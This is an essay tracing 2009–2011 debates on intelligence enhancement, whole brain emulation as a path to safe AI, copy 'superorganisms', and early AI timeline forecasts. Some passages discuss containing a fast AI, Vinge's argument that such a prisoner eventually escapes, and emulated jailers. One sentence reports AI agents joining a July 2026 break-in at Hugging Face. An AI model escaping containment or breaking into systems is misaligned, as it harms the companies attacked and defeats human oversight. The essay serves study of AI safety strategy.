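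Roko admitted he had not looked for evidence against his view. Sandberg, who was more cautious, did not know whether enhancement would reduce existential risk, but thought it probably would, because intelligence correlates with cooperation and long-term thinking. He acknowledged that other traits might matter more, such as fearfulness or how heavily people discount the future.

Average test scores have already risen by more than Roko wanted. According to Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, Americans gained about 22 IQ points between 1932 and 2002, while the number of international conflicts under way fell from about six a year in the 1950s to less than one in the new millennium. This is some evidence that smarter populations are not more violent. But the same 70 years included the Second World War and the invention of nuclear weapons, and deaths in armed conflict have risen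 sharply since the early 2010s. Americans also adopted corn ethanol after the gain. Psychologists disagree about how much of the gain was in general intelligence and how much came from familiarity with the kind of abstract puzzles used in the tests, so it is weak evidence for either side.

### Whether smarter people would be safer

The most serious objection was that smarter people would also be better at building dangerous things. Several commenters thought the worst risks, from AI, nanotechnology and engineered viruses, would come from fairly intelligent people who meant well. One added that attack is usually easier than defence. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development strengthens the objection, because a general rise in ability would speed up both dangerous and protective technologies, and the protective ones might not arrive first.

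Another commenter observed that the two groups need not grow equally. Suppose that creating a dangerous technology takes an IQ of 130 and making it safe takes 145. If scores follow a bell curve and the average rises by 15 points, then

| | Share before | Share after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ of 130 or more | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7 times |
| IQ of 145 or more | 0.13% | 2.3% | 17 times |

The people who can make the technology safe become more common relative to those who can create it. This supports Roko's argument if safety depends on the ratio between the two groups, but not if one reckless project is enough to cause a catastrophe, because the number of people able to start one also grows sevenfold.

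Roko's defenders used the reversal test, which Bostrom and Ord had proposed in 2006. Under this test, anyone who thinks raising a trait would be harmful should explain why lowering it would not be beneficial, or suspect themselves of status quo bias. Presumably nobody would lower intelligence by putting lead in the water supply to reduce existential risk. One critic accepted the implication, at least at first, and said capping everybody's IQ at 100 would make life worse but drastically reduce the risk. The reply was that such a cap might reduce the risk in any one year, but humanity would probably never become permanently safe, so disaster would be almost certain eventually.

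The test assumes that risk rises or falls steadily with intelligence near the present average, but it may not do so at every level. Risk might be low in a population unable to build advanced weapons, rise as people learn to build them, and fall again once nearly everyone is wise enough not to use them or able to guard against those who would. One commenter believed such a safe level existed and thought the difficulty was "getting to that level of intelligence without mishap". If so, a modest enhancement could be worse than either none or a very large one, and Roko's proposal would most likely have produced a modest one.

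The commenters also argued about the Cuban missile crisis. One credited intelligence with preventing a nuclear war, because American and Soviet leaders had correctly guessed each other's reasoning after a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane. Another thought the willingness to consider consequences had mattered much more than IQ. The best-known episode of the crisis fits the second view at least as well. The captain of a Soviet submarine wanted to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and by some accounts a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. The captain was exhausted and the submarine was running out of air, but nothing in the story suggests that he was unintelligent.

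An enhancer would not reach everyone at once, and its effect on risk would depend on who got it first. Scientists and programmers would have more reason to take it than the average voter, so AI research might speed up years before politics improved. Some participants preferred to help the ablest people directly, an idea that Wei Dai developed in 2011. Others thought too few people might want the drug. If most of the benefit of a smarter population goes to society as a whole, each person may prefer to avoid the side effects and let everybody else take it.

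Julian Savulescu, a philosopher at Oxford, thought intelligence was the wrong trait to start with. In an October 2009 talk in Sydney, summarised in IEET's *Genetically Enhance Humanity or Face Extinction* (2009), he argued that evolution had left people with too little altruism, willingness to cooperate and concern for the future. He said they would have to alter their political institutions, severely restrain their technology or change their own nature. He and the philosopher Ingmar Persson feared that cognitive enhancement would speed up the development of weapons of mass destruction. They wanted "moral enhancement" through drugs or genetic engineering but, BioEdge reported, conceded that nothing strong enough was scientifically possible.

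### What enhancers can do

Nobody had a suitable intelligence enhancer either, and nobody has produced one since. Twelve days after Roko's first post, Gottfredson (2009), in *4 Decisions in Promoting Cognitive Enhancements*, asked a workshop at the Future of Humanity Institute to assume an enhancer that raised general intelligence by improving the brain's physiology, without effort from the person taking it. Roko's proposal needs much the same assumption.

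In a 2009 review of existing methods, Bostrom and Sandberg gave a rule of thumb that drugs and other biomedical treatments improved performance on a typical test task by 10–20%. This is not the same as 10–20 IQ points, because a person can remember a somewhat longer list of words without reasoning better. Training could produce far larger gains, sometimes tenfold or more, but only on narrow tasks such as memorising digits.

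Later research has made the drugs look weaker. Roberts and colleagues (2020) combined placebo-controlled trials of three prescription drugs in healthy adults. Doctors prescribe modafinil for narcolepsy, and methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine mainly for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The effects are in standard deviations:

| Drug | Overall effect | Largest effects on particular abilities |
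|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 0.12 | Updating memory, 0.28 |
| Methylphenidate | 0.21 | Recall, 0.43; sustained attention, 0.42 |
| Dextroamphetamine | No significant effect | None |

If the overall effects were gains in general intelligence, they would equal about two IQ points for modafinil and three for methylphenidate, compared with the 15 that Roko wanted. Even these estimates are generous, because the trials tested abilities such as memory and attention shortly after people took the drug.

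A trial by Bowman and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to the kind of reasoning Roko cared about. Forty people took each of the three drugs or a placebo and then solved knapsack problems, in which they had to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The drugs apparently made them more motivated, as they spent more time and made more moves, but they chose less valuable sets on average.

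The largest proven gains come from correcting deficiencies. A post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre reported that people in iodine-deficient populations scored 12.5–13.5 IQ points lower than people elsewhere. James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil later estimated that adding iodine to American salt in the 1920s raised IQ by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population. That is Roko's full standard deviation, from a cheap additive, but a person with enough iodine gains nothing from more. Schooling also raises IQ, by about one to five points for each additional year, according to a 2018 meta-analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob. Both methods are well worth using, but they mainly affect children, who take decades to become voters and researchers.

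This delay, which Yudkowsky had feared in 2006, is still the main practical objection to biological enhancement as protection against AI. *New cause area*, a recent Effective Altruism Forum proposal in favor of enhancement, replies that nobody should be more than 80% confident that AI of human-level generality will arrive within 15 years. It adds that if such AI is coming that soon, the main hope is to delay it, and humanity would still need a long-term way out. This is a reasonable case for some research on enhancement, but it makes the plan depend on either slow AI progress or a long pause. Supporters and critics also still disagree about whether enhancement would raise or lower the risk from AI. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) predicts that smarter humans will lower it, but a companion piece, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, lists every reason the same author could think of why they might raise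 it.

### From better brains to copied ones

By the time LessWrong discussed Savulescu's talk, Roko had a more specific reason for wanting a smarter population. He thought AI was a problem that affected everyone but that few people could see, so little money or effort would go into solving it, and even a thousand years might not be long enough. One participant replied that funding depends on politics and institutions, and that clever people are also prone to groupthink. He thought people learn more reliably from real-world feedback than by being intelligent. Roko answered that Friendly AI might provide no feedback, since the first failure could kill everyone.

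Public concern about AI has since grown greatly without any intelligence enhancement, largely because people have used capable systems and seen some of them go wrong. That supports the case for feedback, but it does not show that warnings will always come before a fatal mistake.

Roko was already moving towards another plan, writing that he increasingly preferred building brain emulations to designing AI from scratch. Researchers could edit an emulation's mental state and watch what happened before taking a larger step. Others objected that this would mean experimenting on conscious beings, and that edited minds might lose human values. One of them preferred to copy a few carefully chosen geniuses, speed up the copies and wait for them to solve Friendly AI.

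## Salamon and Shulman's proposal to use emulations as a step towards safe AI

Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute also asked whether fast copies of carefully chosen people could solve Friendly AI. Salamon presented their answer in a talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The transcript is undated, but she most probably gave the talk at AGI-11, a research conference in Mountain View, California, in August 2011. Her abstract for that conference, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (2011), covers the same material. *Report on the Fourth Conference* describes a lively workshop there on the future of AGI.

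### Emulation as a passing stage

Salamon gave four reasons why AI could change the world very quickly. Its owners could copy it, they could run it on faster computers, many copies of one mind could easily cooperate, and it might improve itself. The first three apply to emulations too, so she did not claim that emulations were harmless. But she thought they were a "relatively known quantity", because each would start with the values of a particular person. She acknowledged the drawback by showing a picture of marching soldiers.

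She also thought that a world with emulations could not last. If human researchers can design an AI, emulated researchers can design one faster, and they will unless something permanently stops the research. They might also improve themselves. Salamon compared the brain to "spaghetti code", a program so tangled that nobody can safely change one part of it, but people could try thousands of small variations on copies of a brain and immediately spread any that worked.

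Salamon's map of possible futures has four stable states: human extinction, totalitarianism, a controlled intelligence explosion and an uncontrolled one. Business as usual and emulation are both unstable, and each can lead to any of the four. She thought civilisation was probably more likely to reach a good stable state by passing through emulation than by going straight to AI. This can be true even if emulation is unsafe, because the odds of a good outcome without it are poor.

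### What a four-year lead would be worth

When several groups race to build AI, each is tempted to neglect safety in order to finish first. Salamon pointed out that the United States was four years ahead of the next country to build a nuclear bomb. Suppose the leading group in an AI race has the same lead, develops emulation first and can run its emulated researchers 1,000 times faster than ordinary people think. They then have

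4 calendar years × 1,000 = 4,000 subjective years

to design safety measures before anyone catches up. Even a six-month lead at 100 times normal speed would give them 50 years.

The example needs a great deal of computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a detailed emulation would take 10²² operations a second at normal speed, so one researcher at 1,000 times that speed would take 10²⁵. A project that could only just afford its first emulation would have to wait for computing to become a thousand times cheaper, which would take 11 to 19 years, depending on which of the roadmap's two trends held. The group gets its 4,000 years only if powerful computers are available long before emulation works. Salamon stated this condition and expected neuroscience to be the last obstacle.

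Buying more processors is not enough to speed up an emulation, however. The roadmap's model updates each part of the brain about 10,000 times a second. At 1,000 times normal speed, every update has to finish within a ten-millionth of a second, including any communication between processors. A group that could not manage this might run 1,000 copies at normal speed instead, which would also give it 4,000 years of work in four calendar years. This would be just as good if the copies could divide the work, but much worse if each result depended on the one before, as Yudkowsky thought was the case in Friendly AI research.

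Fast thinkers also have to wait for slow experiments. A three-month training run for a large AI model would last 250 subjective years at this speed. In 2011, the institute expected safety research to consist mostly of mathematics and philosophy, which need little equipment. Much of safety research in the 2020s consists of experiments on large trained models, so a thousandfold speed-up would now help much less than Salamon's figure implies.

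The example also assumes that competitors stay four years behind. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 with help from spies in the American project, but it still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. A thief who copied the files of an emulation project would have both the technology and the emulated researchers, and would need only computers to run them. The leading group must also choose to use its lead to work on safety, whereas the United States used much of its four years to build more bombs.

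In *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, a LessWrong discussion from 2012, a participant arguing with Wei Dai pointed out that emulation would give more subjective time to careless AI researchers as well as careful ones. If everybody works 1,000 times faster, the race to build AI ends sooner. Friendly AI researchers gain only if they get far ahead of everyone else in using emulation, and he thought this was no more likely than solving Friendly AI without it.

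Wei Dai thought that the race for emulation would at least be fairer. In a direct race to AI, the Friendly AI researchers have the harder task and need much greater resources than their competitors, but in a race for emulation both sides have the same task and a small margin might be enough. He added that a group that dominated emulation would already have most of what an AI could give it, so it would have no strong reason to rush to build one. The other participant answered that it might do so out of "natural stupidity". He concluded that people should develop enough theory beforehand to make a deliberate delay respectable.

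A small lead is enough only if the winner can then hold its competitors back. Otherwise they will soon have emulations too, and the original problem will return at a faster pace.

### Familiar minds and faster guards

Salamon's abstract lists three other ways emulations might help. First, people already know a good deal about human psychology, so they could select suitable candidates for scanning and design institutions in which emulations would do best by behaving well. They could also put an emulation in a staged situation, restore it to its original state and repeat the test until they knew how it would behave in a particular job. Salamon compared this to the Panopticon, a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching them. She called the idea dystopian and accepted that moral objections might prevent it.

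Psychologists know how people behave over ordinary lifetimes, but nobody knows what 4,000 years of work would do to a person, or how being one of 10,000 copies would affect them. The group could restart each researcher from a saved version every five subjective years to stop their values from drifting. Using the whole lead would then take 800 successive versions of each researcher, and each version would have to spend some of its five years learning from notes what the previous ones had discovered.

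Second, emulations could monitor a later, less human AI. Vinge had argued that a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers will eventually get out. Emulated jailers could be numerous and think nearly as fast as the prisoner. This would remove the AI's advantage in speed, but not any advantage in intelligence.

The third way depends on how much thinking researchers can do for each unit of computing power. Salamon mentioned Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months, which he called "Moore's Law of Mad Science". As computers get faster, people can use brute force and run enormous searches that they do not understand. Emulated researchers would speed up along with their computers, so from their point of view the computers would stop getting faster. Salamon hoped that they would then rely more on theory and find it easier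 to keep track of their experiments.

But by the time computers stopped getting faster, from the emulations' point of view, they would already be fast enough to be dangerous. By the roadmap's figures, a machine that runs one emulation could instead run 100,000 AIs that used computing power as efficiently as the brain does. Researchers who wanted to try brute force would have plenty of computing power from the start.

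Salamon also suggested that emulations might take a longer view because they could live indefinitely and would already have lived through one radical change in technology. This is a guess about their character, and choosing the right people to scan would probably matter more.

### Copied clans

Shulman had studied what happens when large groups of copies cooperate more closely than people do. He presented this work at an Oxford seminar in January 2010 as *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, and developed it in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He uses "superorganism", a term familiar from ant and bee colonies, to mean a group of related emulations whose members are willing to die for its shared aims.

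Shulman argued that such a group would be much more productive than ordinary emulations. A person's output varies greatly with tiredness, boredom and distraction. The owner of an emulation could save it at its best moment, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might increase output several-fold, but it requires workers who do not mind being deleted.

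The group could make larger gains by experimenting on its members, though self-interested emulations would try to escape. It could teach a million copies by different methods, keep the one that learned most and delete the others. It could also alter the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might work, and the group could build the next generation from these.

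Some people would probably volunteer. Shulman cited a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned towards, the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. For someone with this view, being replaced by a copy saved last night may be no worse than forgetting an evening of heavy drinking. Others might accept deletion for a cause. A soldier willing to die once for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies would carry on with her life.

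Competition would favour such people even if few existed at first. In Hanson's economy of copied workers, wages fall until they barely pay for the workers' computers, so even slightly less productive workers cannot earn enough to keep running. As an invented example, a superorganism might start with 1% of the emulation population and grow 5% more than its competitors in every round of copying. It would reach 99% after about 188 rounds, or a little over three and a half years at one round a week.

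A country could ban such practices, but it might then fall behind one that did not. Shulman also feared that superorganisms would be more willing to fight. He imagined two countries, either of which could completely destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90% of its own population in the retaliation. For ordinary people this means a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could regard the same loss as no worse than its everyday deletions, because it could replace its members after capturing enough resources to build new computers. Nuclear deterrence depends on leaders who fear retaliation, and superorganisms would fear it much less.

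The same loyalty could help a government keep permanent control. In his reply to Hanson, Shulman had already described a government regularly replacing loyal copies from saved versions. Here he imagined an army, police force and civil service made up of such copies, with perhaps one officer for every other resident. He noted that the officers could uphold a liberal constitution or prevent anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, but could equally maintain a permanent totalitarian state. A dictator with such officers would not depend, as dictators usually have, on people who might rebel.

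Yet Shulman thought superorganisms might reduce another danger. If emulations compete without limit, they may have to adopt every change that makes them more productive, even one that risks insanity or alters their values. The winners could be very efficient but lack everything earlier people valued, including happiness, humour and perhaps consciousness. Only worldwide coordination could stop this, and superorganisms would be unusually good at coordinating.

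For example, two hostile countries could agree to limit a dangerous technology and send joint teams of copies to inspect both territories. Each side would trust its own members. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, to keep them from hiding codes. They would also regularly return to a saved state, which would erase their memory of any secrets they had seen. Each country could then admit inspectors without giving away information useful for an attack. Many countries might eventually combine into what Bostrom called a singleton, a single authority able to control competition everywhere.

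Emulations would therefore make a bad world government more likely and unrestrained competition less likely. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson described the institute as dedicated to the idea that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. The institute's main argument, he said, was that someone will soon design an artificial mind able to grow quickly from very stupid to extremely smart. He called Shulman's paper an auxiliary argument, and it does describe another way a single mind could come to rule, without anyone designing an AI.

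Shulman's solution was to select, test and educate the first emulations carefully, so that whoever eventually took control would still care about human values. A small number of choices would therefore matter a great deal, because a flaw in the original person would be present in every copy, and a trick that persuaded or deceived one copy would probably work on all of them.

### Whether emulation could be made to come first

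Salamon was least certain that anyone could make emulation arrive before AI. Emulation needs fast computers, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, which interprets the images. She thought progress in computing would be hard to speed up, presumably because a large industry was already working on it, whereas researchers could automate imaging and funders could pay for more neuroscience. But progress in all three areas would also help people build neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular person, so trying to accelerate emulation might produce neuromorphic AI first.

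Neuromorphic AI could be the worst of the options. An emulation behaves in a familiar way because it copies a whole person, including their motives, and the designers of an AI built from scratch might at least understand their design. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people could build a neuromorphic AI from pieces copied from the brain without deeply understanding it, and that it would not have human motives by default.

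In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom predicted that work on emulation would produce a crude and distorted human-like mind before it succeeded, and that it would probably lead to neuromorphic AI even earlier.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion doubted this, arguing that knowing how neurons work would bring people no closer to neuromorphic AI than knowing how transistors work brings them to ordinary AI. The reply was that evolution had already adapted neurons for building intelligence, that the brain provides a working example of how to connect them, and that researchers would be able to simulate some of its simpler parts before the whole.

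By one informal account, people at the Future of Humanity Institute who knew more neurobiology generally thought it harder to get neuromorphic AI from partial work on emulation. This is some reason to think the institute's critics of emulation exaggerated the danger, though neurobiologists are not necessarily good judges of what AI engineers can do with an incomplete theory.

### The 2009 poll and the 2011 workshop

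People who wanted emulation to come first did not necessarily want to accelerate it. Salamon began her abstract with an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, the "vast majority" of whom believed emulation would allow a safer path to AGI. A participant in what was probably the same workshop remembered that everyone had hoped emulation would arrive first, but attributed this mainly to fear of a hard takeoff and little to optimism about emulation.

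Salamon did not say how many people took part or how the question was worded. Participants in a Singularity Summit workshop were also a highly selected group. The New Atlantis reported that the Summit opened with Salamon's talk on the promise and peril of the future, followed by Sandberg's technical roadmap for emulation, so some participants had probably just heard the case for emulation.

The choice of participants can greatly affect a poll's results. Bostrom and Vincent Müller later asked several groups which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, 46% of participants at AGI conferences included whole brain emulation, but none of the respondents from among the 100 most cited AI researchers did. This question was about feasibility, while the 2009 poll was about safety, but it is hard to believe that the most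 cited researchers would have produced the same majority in 2009. That poll is good evidence of what some insiders hoped for, but it does little to show that they were right.

Salamon and Muehlhauser reported on a more thorough discussion, a two-day workshop after the 2011 Summit. Its participants gave humanity roughly a 14% chance of a good outcome if de novo AI came first, whether or not anyone had tried to make it Friendly. Wei Dai and his opponent in the LessWrong discussion both thought this too optimistic.

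Despite these poor odds, the participants tentatively recommended against a push for emulation. Their deciding reason was that work on emulation would, if anything, bring some kind of superintelligence sooner, which they thought would leave less time to prepare. The report acknowledged many shortcomings in how it had collected the participants' opinions.

A rough calculation shows how timing could outweigh the benefits of emulation. Take the 14% from the workshop and invent the other figures. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 30% if emulation comes first, and a push for emulation raises the chance of that order by five percentage points. This adds

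0.05 × (0.30 − 0.14) = 0.008

or 0.8 percentage points, to humanity's chances. Suppose de novo AI still comes first in 80% of cases, and its earlier arrival reduces the chance of success from 14% to 13%. This subtracts

0.80 × (0.14 − 0.13) = 0.008

and the benefit disappears. Any chance of producing neuromorphic AI instead makes the push harmful. A small loss of preparation time matters this much because it affects all the futures in which the push fails to change the order.

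Wei Dai asked whether the same argument meant that people should not accelerate de novo AI either. Muehlhauser agreed that it did, but the institute still supported research on topics such as decision theory, which it thought would help safety more than it helped AI in general. Wei Dai suggested looking for similar topics within emulation, where he thought they might be easier to find than in Friendly AI. He had mostly stopped working on decision theory because it seemed to help unfriendly AI just as much.

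Scanning may be such a topic. A researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute wanted to develop it first and to emphasise copying actual people, since images of a brain do not by themselves explain how it thinks. This would reduce the danger of neuromorphic AI as long as nobody could interpret the images. But if neuroscience suddenly caught up, many scans and powerful computers would be ready to use at once.

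Salamon also mentioned a different order, in which a limited and partly controlled AI helps people develop emulation, and the emulations then design a more advanced AI. Events since then have been closer to this order than to her main proposal, because researchers now use AI to trace neurons in brain images. But developers are improving these AI systems without waiting for emulation.

### One dangerous transition or two

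Even if emulation could come first, humanity would have to survive the arrival of emulations and then the arrival of AI, instead of the one dangerous transition involved in going straight to AI. Bostrom made this central to his analysis in *Superintelligence*. The first transition would therefore have to make the second much safer.

Let *a* be the chance that humanity gets through a direct transition to AI. Let *w* be the chance that it gets through the arrival of emulations, and *b* the chance that it then gets through the arrival of AI. Emulation first is better only if

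*wb* > *a*.

The workshop's estimate of *a* is 0.14. If *w* is only 0.5, emulations still improve the odds as long as *b* is above 0.28. But for someone who thinks *a* is 0.8, developing emulations first cannot be better if *w* is also 0.8, even if the emulations make AI perfectly safe. Bostrom concluded that this order should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about humanity's ability to manage AI directly.

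He thought that developing emulations first would probably make the later AI transition less dangerous, but he did not know whether it would reduce the total danger. The case for promoting emulation also depends on having little worry about neuromorphic AI or a world with many competing powers, and on expecting emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time by default. If one is far ahead, extra money will not change which arrives first. He added that emulation was unlikely to arrive by surprise, since it needs large scanning facilities and years of visible preparation, whereas someone might always have an unexpected idea about AI.

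Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, studied the dangers of the first transition with Sandberg in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014). They thought emulation would generally be safer if it arrived sooner, while computers were slower, because its effects would then be more gradual. With less confidence, they suggested that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understood them might be safer, because more people's emulations would then exist from the beginning.

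This advice conflicts with Salamon's example. Her leading group gets thousands of years of thinking time because fast computers are already plentiful when emulation begins to work. Eckersley and Sandberg wanted emulation to arrive before computers were that powerful, so that nobody could suddenly run huge numbers of very fast copies. A group that can do 4,000 years of safety research in four years could do as much weapons research instead. On slower computers, emulation would be less dangerous but would contribute less to solving Friendly AI.

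Eckersley and Sandberg also thought that much depended on computer security. If owners can protect their computers, emulations have to pay for the machines they run on, so their numbers grow only as fast as they can pay. If computing power is easy to steal, a hostile emulation can multiply on other people's machines, and countries have reason to fear a sudden attack. Open research would probably make emulation safer if computers can be secured, but more dangerous if they can't. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favoured open research and free software, but a group that published everything would have little chance of keeping a four-year lead.

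Salamon and Shulman's case for secure computers looks weaker after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part. The agents were not emulations, but the attack showed that software able to plan and cooperate can break into a well-known technology company's systems.

### The return of the idea

Interest in emulation as a route to safety revived in 2023, when many people came to expect powerful AI sooner. The Foresight Institute asked that year whether a concerted effort could still change the order in which emulation and AI arrived. It said the strategy would be viable only if AI was not extremely close, money and effort could greatly speed up emulation, and this did not create other dangers. Sandberg asked in the title of his talk at the institute's workshop whether emulation and AI were a match made in heaven, a race between the tortoise and the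 hare, or "Too Little, Too Late?"

The second condition is especially doubtful. Saad (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, described progress towards detailed emulations of the human brain as modest compared with that of AI companies, and thought such emulations might not be feasible for decades. The default arrival dates of emulation and AI are therefore no longer close together, which Bostrom's analysis required them to be. People who want emulation first now need a long pause in AI development as well as faster neuroscience.

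The spillover Salamon worried about has been less important than she might have expected. Artificial neural networks borrowed some early ideas from the brain, but their rapid progress since 2012 has come mainly from more computing power and data and better engineering, with little contribution from brain scanning. This doesn't show that emulation research is harmless, because that research has not yet produced a detailed account of how the brain learns.

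*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that such an account would be dangerous, since AI developers could use the brain's algorithms long before anyone had emulated a person. It allows an exception if another group has already discovered those algorithms, because an emulation project would then reveal little new, and racing to finish it might be worthwhile.

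## Forecasts of 2009–2011 about which route would arrive first

The case for putting emulation or enhancement first depended on how long AI would take. There would be no time to raise a generation of smarter researchers if AI was twenty years away, but time for almost anything if it was two centuries away. Participants seldom attached probabilities to dates, though there were a few attempts to collect such estimates between 2009 and 2011.

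### The Uncertain Future

The Uncertain Future was a website where visitors could build their own forecast of when human-level AI would arrive. The Singularity Institute did most of the work in the summer of 2008 and announced its release in December 2009. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) explained the idea in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*. The best-known futurists each told one detailed story, often with great confidence, although others were equally confident of a different one. Psychologists had found that even experts trust a scenario too much when it is specific and easy to picture. Rayhawk and colleagues wanted people to estimate each part of the problem separately, and always as a range. They reported that for many users, even the most likely story turned out to have less than half the total probability.

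The Uncertain Future's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"* divides the forecast into four parts: whether human-level AI is possible, how long it will take if nothing unusual happens, how a catastrophe might interrupt the research, and how smarter researchers might speed it up.

The designers used "neuromorphic AI" for software that copies a human brain in enough detail to work, even if its programmers do not fully understand it. This is close to what Sandberg and Bostrom called a generic emulation, so "brain copy" is a less confusing name. All other AI, including AI that borrows only broad principles from the brain, counted as designed. *A5 Math* gives the formula for brain copies:

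P(brain copy by year *t*) = P(AI is possible) × P(enough hardware by *t*) × P(enough neuroscience by *t*)

There is enough hardware once the best-funded project can afford it, which means that

computing power per dollar × budget ≥ computing power needed.

Users gave ranges for the budget, the computing power needed and the year in which Moore's law would end. For designed AI they simply chose a typical date and a spread. *A6 Math* combines the two routes:

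P(any AI) = P(copy) + P(designed) − P(copy) × P(designed)

If a user thinks there is a 20% chance of a brain copy by 2040 and a 40% chance of designed AI, the chance of at least one is 52%, assuming the two are independent.

Users who had no opinion could load the designers' interpretation of a published view. The dates follow a lognormal curve that starts in 1950, so late surprises can be much larger than early ones. The settings for four well-known researchers imply these forecasts for designed AI:

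| Researcher | Median date | Chance by 2026 | Chance by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | 2040 | 7% | 99% |
| Nick Bostrom | 2050 | 28% | 65% |
| Douglas Hofstadter | 2098 | Below 1% | 18% |
| John McCarthy | 2150 | 2% | 13% |

The designers based these curves on a few sentences by each person. McCarthy had said that AI might take five years or 500, and Hofstadter had said only that there was still a very long way to go, so the precise numbers are mostly the designers' own.

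The formulas also treat the quantities as independent. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls this unrealistic, because a brain copy that must include every neuron will need both more hardware and better neuroscience. Suppose each has a 50% chance of being ready by some year. The chance that both are ready is 25% if they are independent, but 50% if they always succeed or fail together. When the two routes are combined, assuming independence can instead overstate the chance of success. Two independent 50% chances give a 75% chance of at least one success, but only 50% if both routes succeed in exactly the same futures.

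*A8 Math* covers setbacks. Users estimated how often a nuclear war, or some other disaster large enough to set back science worldwide, would occur between 2010 and 2070. At a constant rate of *r* a year, the chance of at least one disaster in those sixty years is

1 − *e*<sup>−60*r*</sup>.

The designers based one sample setting on a pessimistic remark by the astronomer Martin Rees. Its median rate was 0.5% a year, which comes to about 26% by 2070.

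*How your answers were used to produce the timeline above* describes the final graph as showing the chance that either human-level AI or a catastrophe would have occurred by each year. Users could compare their curves for brain copies and designed AI, but that graph combined the two and did not show which was likely to come first.

### Enhancement as a way to get AI sooner

The designers included human enhancement only because it would speed up AI research. *A9 Math* measures progress in "science years". If enhanced researchers have done ten extra years' worth of work by 2050, AI arrives in 2050 instead of 2060.

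Most of the extra researchers would come from iterated embryo selection, a proposed way of breeding several generations of embryos in a laboratory and choosing the best each time. It requires cheap genome sequencing and artificial gametes, which are eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. Users estimated when both would be available, how many future researchers parents would conceive this way each year (*B*) and how many ordinary researchers each would be worth (*E*). They also chose a multiplier *A* for drugs and other enhancements. The designers started with 100,000 ordinary researchers and counted selected children from the age of 20, so the science years achieved in year *t* are

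*A<sub>t</sub>* × (100,000 + Σ *B<sub>t−n</sub>E<sub>t−n</sub>*) ÷ 100,000, summed over all *n* ≥ 20.

Even a large and very successful programme would do nothing for the first twenty years and not much for several years after that. As an invented example, suppose that from 2020 parents conceive 1,000 selected children a year who become researchers, each as productive as ten ordinary ones, and that there are no other enhancements. Research first speeds up in 2040, when it goes 10% faster than normal. It goes 20% faster in 2041 and so on, until it is a little more than twice as fast in 2050. By the end of 2050, the total gain is equal to 6.6 years of research at the normal speed.

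The designers assumed that a million researchers working for one year achieve as much as a thousand working for a thousand years. Yudkowsky thought Friendly AI research was nothing like this. Users also could not enter anything about safety, a more serious limitation for the strategic question, so if enhancement succeeds, the graph looks the same whether the result is wonderful or everyone dies. People who wanted enhancement first hoped that smarter researchers would build a Friendly AI, but in the model smarter researchers only build an AI earlier.

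The Uncertain Future cited a 2008 report in which independent experts in the Hinxton Group predicted that researchers would derive eggs and sperm from stem cells between 2013 and 2018. No clinic has yet produced a child from such gametes. Sequencing did become cheap, falling to about $1,000 a genome in the mid-2010s, so the harder requirement, making the gametes, has held the technique back.

### What conference participants expected

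On 16 January 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom gave participants at the Future of Humanity Institute's Winter Intelligence conference a questionnaire asking when they expected human-level machine intelligence. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 replies, a response rate of about 41%. Sandberg and Bostrom defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. They asked participants to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress.

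Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel had done a similar survey at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, and published it in 2011 as *How long until human-level AI?* According to AI Impacts, a project that collects AI forecasts, 21 people took part. They estimated separately when an AI would be able to pass the Turing test (conversing well enough that judges mistake it for a person), pass third grade and do work worthy of a Nobel prize. The table gives the median answers from both surveys.

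| Survey and milestone | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, third grade | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| AGI-09, Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| AGI-09, Nobel-quality work | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |
| Winter Intelligence, human-level AI | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |

The forecasts behind the medians varied widely. Half of the Oxford respondents' dates for a 50% chance of human-level AI fell between 2040 and 2080, and the latest was 3050. Two respondents thought human-level AI was impossible.

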